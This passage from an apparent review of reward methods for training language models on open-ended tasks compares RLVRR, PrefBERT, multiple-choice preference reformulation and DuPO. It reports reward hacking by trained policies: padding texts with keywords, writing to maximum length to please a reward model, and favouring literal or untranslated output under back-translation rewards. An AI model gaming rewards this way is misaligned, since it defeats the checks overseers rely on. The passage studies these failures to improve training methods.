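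Suppose the keywords from a reference story are "storm", "lamp" and "ship", in that order. A rollout that mentions the lamp first, then the storm and the ship, has two of three in order and scores 2/3. A rollout that mentions all three in order but repeats "lamp" five times contains seven keywords, so it scores 3/7. When the researchers removed this penalty for repetition by rewarding the share of keywords present instead, the 3B model's average fell from 31.1 to 17.8, about the same as with no content reward, because the policy wrote extremely long texts to fit in more keywords.

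In its main result, RLVRR beat supervised fine-tuning that used ten times as many prompts, but only by 0.6 to 1.5 points. RLVRR used three references per prompt, so it had 30,000 reference texts against 100,000. With one reference per prompt, the 3B model scored 30.7, only 0.2 points above supervised fine-tuning on the larger set. The lead doesn't depend entirely on the AI judge, because RLVRR was also ahead by about 2 to 4 points on IFEval, where a program checks whether a response follows precise instructions.

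A clearer advantage is that RLVRR did less damage to the model's other abilities. Supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 prompts lowered the 3B model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66.8 to 60.4, while RLVRR raised it to 67.9. Preparing the references and checks cost only about $21. Compared with random rewards, the checks made each training step 0.7% slower, while a reward model made it 8.3% slower.

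The reward still depends on the stronger model's judgment, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the references and decided which words in them matter. Rewarding those words is reasonable for factual questions, since any good answer about Facebook's new name has to contain "Meta", but not for stories. A story in which a gale puts out the light and a vessel strikes the rocks contains none of the keywords "storm", "lamp" and "ship", so it earns nothing for content. More references help only if one of them happens to use the same words as the story. None of the five tests is mainly about fiction, so they don't show how much this matters.

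By one measure, responses were about as alike after training with RLVRR as after training with the reward model. The researchers sampled five responses per prompt and measured their overlap with Self-BLEU, which was 24.0 for RLVRR and 23.9 for the reward model. But Self-BLEU counts shared phrases, so five stories with the same plot in different words would look varied.

### A small model that has seen ratings

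A learned score can reflect that "gale" and "storm" are close in meaning. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained PrefBERT, a model with only 150 million parameters, to rate a response from 1 to 5 given a reference. They trained it on about 19,000 rated examples, most of them answers to questions and instructions. The predicted rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1, is the reward.

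They used it to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and compared it with three other rewards. ROUGE-L rewards the longest series of words shared with the reference, BERTScore compares words by their meaning in context, and the third is an ordinary reward model that doesn't see the reference. GPT-4 rated the responses to the whole test set, and four of the researchers rated responses to 150 of the prompts without knowing which model had written each response.

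| Training | Rated 4 or 5 by GPT-4 | Rated 4 or 5 by people | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% | 194 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14% | 13% | 146 |
| RL, ROUGE-L | 41% | 42% | 182 |
| RL, BERTScore | 48% | 41% | 180 |
| RL, PrefBERT | 71% | 51% | 258 |
| RL, reward model | 72% | 32% | 710 |

GPT-4 rated the policy trained with PrefBERT and the one trained with the reward model about equally, but people much preferred the PrefBERT policy. Training with the reward model had led the other policy to keep writing until it reached the maximum length. The PrefBERT policy may have avoided this because a reference shows the scorer roughly how long an answer should be.

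The human ratings are a strength of this experiment, but the raters were testing their own method. The paper also reports 51% as PrefBERT's overall result but 55% to 60% for each of the three datasets that make it up, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Training with ROUGE-L or BERTScore as the reward improved the model little according to the human raters and made it worse according to GPT-4. The ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 during the whole run, so it probably gave the policy little to learn from.

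PrefBERT seems to reward more than similarity to the reference. Many of the references are casual answers from Reddit, and the policy trained to imitate them did worst. That policy used structured formatting in 16% of its responses, while the one trained with PrefBERT did so in 81%, up from 29% before training. The policy can't have picked up this habit from the references, so PrefBERT probably learned from its rated examples to give higher scores to well-organised answers in general. In that respect it is a small reward model that uses a reference as an aid, and it can have the same kinds of bias as other reward models.

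The experiment does not show how PrefBERT would score a lighthouse story that is as good as the reference but entirely different from it. PrefBERT has learned to rate a response against the reference, so it may well give the story a lower score for being different. Li and colleagues list creative writing as future work.

### Learning to choose between two responses

*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, from Baidu, turns each pair in existing preference data into a question. The policy reads a prompt and two responses in random order, reasons about them and answers "A" or "B". A program gives a reward of 1 if the choice matches the stored label and 0 otherwise.

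The check is exact, but it only compares a letter with a label that people or models supplied earlier. As with the judge in *Writing-Zero*, "verifiable" means that agreement with a preference can be checked. If a plain lighthouse story is labeled as the better one and the policy argues well for the lyrical one, the policy gets no reward.

It is less clear whether learning to choose also teaches a policy to write. A policy that learns to notice a stock phrase in someone else's story might avoid it in its own, since it uses the same weights for both. But no reward depends on a story the policy wrote, and the responses became very short when the researchers trained on choices alone. They therefore added ordinary RL with a reward model on another sample of about 1,000 prompts, with a weight of 0.1. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning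 model. The average covers seven benchmarks, including Creative Writing V3.

| Training | Average | Creative Writing V3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 55.6 |
| DPO on the same pairs | 33.8 | 58.3 |
| Reward model on 20,000 general prompts | 37.5 | 69.5 |
| Choices, and reward model on 1,000 of their prompts | 35.6 | 68.5 |
| Choices, and reward model on 1,000 general prompts | 40.8 | 75.7 |

The best version beat ordinary RL with the reward model by 3.3 points, and DPO gained much less from the same pairs. Learning to choose between answers may have improved the policy's writing, but the small part of the training in which it actually wrote something also mattered a great deal. The last two rows use the same multiple-choice questions and differ only in the 1,000 prompts for the reward model, which changed the average by 5.2 points. The researchers didn't train a policy on those 1,000 prompts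 alone, so it's unclear how much the choices added. The best version might have done better simply because a little training with a reward model does less harm than a lot.

The gain also varied between models. It was 2.3 points for a smaller reasoning model and 0.5 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which doesn't reason before answering. On Creative Writing V3, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct did slightly worse than with the reward model alone (57.4 against 57.7). The researchers conclude that the method needs a model that already reasons well. That fits the idea that the policy learns to think about quality and then does so when planning its own writing. However, AI judges scored the writing, so there is no evidence from human readers that the stories improved.

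### Recovering part of the input

The remaining method, *DuPO* (She, Bao and colleagues, 2026), needs neither references nor preferences. It builds on dual learning, a 2016 idea from machine translation. If a translation is good, translating it back should return the original sentence, so the original can serve as the answer key.

Most tasks can't be reversed like this. The answer 408 could come from 17 × 24, 8 × 51 or countless other problems. DuPO therefore hides only part of the input:

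1. Split the input $x$ into a known part $x_k$ and an unknown part $x_u$. For 17 × 24, let 17 be known and 24 unknown.
2. Let the policy solve the full problem and produce an output $y$, such as 408.
3. Give a model $y$ and $x_k$ and have it recover the unknown part. It gets the question "17 times what number is 408?" and answers 24.
4. Compare the recovered part $\hat{x}_u$ with the original and reward the policy according to the distance $d$ between them:

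$$r(x,y) \propto e^{-\lambda\, d(x_u,\, \hat{x}_u)}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how sharply the reward falls with distance. For arithmetic, the distance is 0 if the numbers are equal and 1 if they aren't. If the policy answers 407, the model should calculate that 407 divided by 17 is about 23.94, which doesn't match 24, so the reward is lower. The program computes this reward without being given the right answer, 408.

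This method can deny the reward to a correct answer or give it to a wrong one. Suppose the problem is to find the remainder when 24 is divided by 17, which is 7. With 24 hidden, the model might suggest 41, which also leaves 7, and the policy would lose its reward. Now suppose the problem is to find the area of a triangle with a base of 17 and a height of 24. A policy that fails to halve the product answers 408 instead of 204. If the model also leaves out the halving when it works backward from 408, it recovers 24 and the wrong answer earns the full reward.

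She and her colleagues try to filter out ambiguous questions. They sample many answers to each problem and keep a hidden number only if exactly one of those answers leads back to it. Training without this filter lowered the average score by 3.6 points for one model and 5.4 for another. The filter can't rule out a mistake that the model makes consistently, but such mistakes don't seem to have been common. In a run with Qwen3-4B-Base, DuPO improved about as fast as training with the correct answers, and both reached about 35% after 600 steps.

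Across four models and four mathematics contests, DuPO raised accuracy by an average of 6.4 points. In the first version of *DuPO* (2025), which covered three contests, 6.4 points was the largest gain rather than the average. The size of the gain is uncertain. The paper says each score averages 32 attempts per problem, but every score for these four models, before and after training, corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 30 or 40, as a single attempt would produce. With a single attempt, one problem would be worth around three points. Some Qwen models improve even with random rewards, so the result for Llama-3.1-8B is useful additional evidence. Its average on two easier tests rose from 8.1% to 32.1%, compared with 19.0% for a method that had the answer key.

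### Translating there and back

For translation, DuPO hides the whole source sentence. A model translates the policy's output back into the original language, and BLEU measures how closely the result matches the source. Training started from Seed-X-7B-Instruct, already a strong translation model, and used 1,000 prompts in each of 28 languages.

They tested 50 sentences in each of the 756 directions between these languages. The average COMET score rose from 87.0 to 89.1, and BLEU rose from 28.8 to 30.3. Human experts rated the trained model about level with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and well above Google Translate. The paper's discussion of these ratings doesn't compare the trained model with the model before training, so the evidence that training improved it comes mainly from automatic metrics. COMET wasn't the reward, so it is a fairer test here than in some of the translation work described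 earlier. But many metrics overrate literal translations of idioms, and back-translation encourages such translations.

If the policy translates "Ich verstehe nur Bahnhof" as "I only understand train station", a model that translates this back word for word gets the original sentence, and the reward is perfect. If the policy writes "It's all Greek to me", the model may return a literal German sentence about Greek, or the idiom "Das kommt mir spanisch vor" (literally "that seems Spanish to me"), which means that something seems odd. Neither shares a word with the source, so the good translation gets no credit. Leaving the sentence in German would also make it easy to recover, so the policy could be rewarded for not translating at all unless the developer checks the output language, as in WALAR.

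Even without idioms, the score depends too much on wording. One of the paper's examples is an English sentence about the West losing its Greek philosophical and scientific roots as knowledge of Greek declined. It scored 82 out of 100 on BLEU after a round trip through one Chinese translation. After a round trip through another, it came back as "As understanding of the Greek language gradually fades", with the rest similarly reworded, and scored 16. The researchers call this semantic drift, but most of the meaning survived. Chinese verbs have no tense, so the change from past to present may have come from the back-translation rather than the Chinese translation.

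A distance based on meaning would score the paraphrase more fairly, and might give "It's all Greek to me" the high score it deserves. It still wouldn't lower the score of "I only understand train station", because reconstruction measures whether information has survived, and the full meaning can be recovered even from bad English.

Stories have the opposite problem, since there is too little to recover. If the prompt asks for a story about a lighthouse keeper, a model can guess that from almost any story that fits, so these stories all earn about the same reward. The researchers suggest hiding a more demanding part of the instruction, such as the theme, style or tone, but they haven't tried it. If the hidden word were "melancholy", the safest strategy would be to write that the keeper felt melancholy, because a subtler story might lose the reward. A prompt with a detailed outline would give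 the model more to recover, but only about the plot.

### Meaning, content and form

The methods reward different qualities of a text. Back-translation rewards preserving the source's meaning and much of its wording. RLVRR rewards selected content and the outward form of the reference, but a program that checks for "storm", "lamp" and "ship" in the right order can't distinguish a story in which the ship is saved from one in which it is lost. Word overlap mixes content and form without separating the important words from the rest. PrefBERT may reward meaning, content and form, to the extent that it learned to do so from its rated examples. Multiple-choice training doesn't directly reward any quality of the policy's own writing.

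Overlap rewards and RLVRR give a copy of the reference the highest possible score or close to it. A policy can therefore improve until it resembles the reference, but it gains nothing by surpassing it. Such rewards are useful for teaching a small model what a larger one already does, as most of the experiments with references did, but they can't train a model to improve on the best available writer. DuPO has no such ceiling in mathematics, where a correct answer is as good as an answer can be, but in translation it can't distinguish between outputs once the source can be recovered from all of them.

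None of these rewards measures how a story affects its reader. A model can recover the lighthouse keeper from either "The Letter" or "The Lamp", and whichever story happens to be more like the reference scores higher against it.
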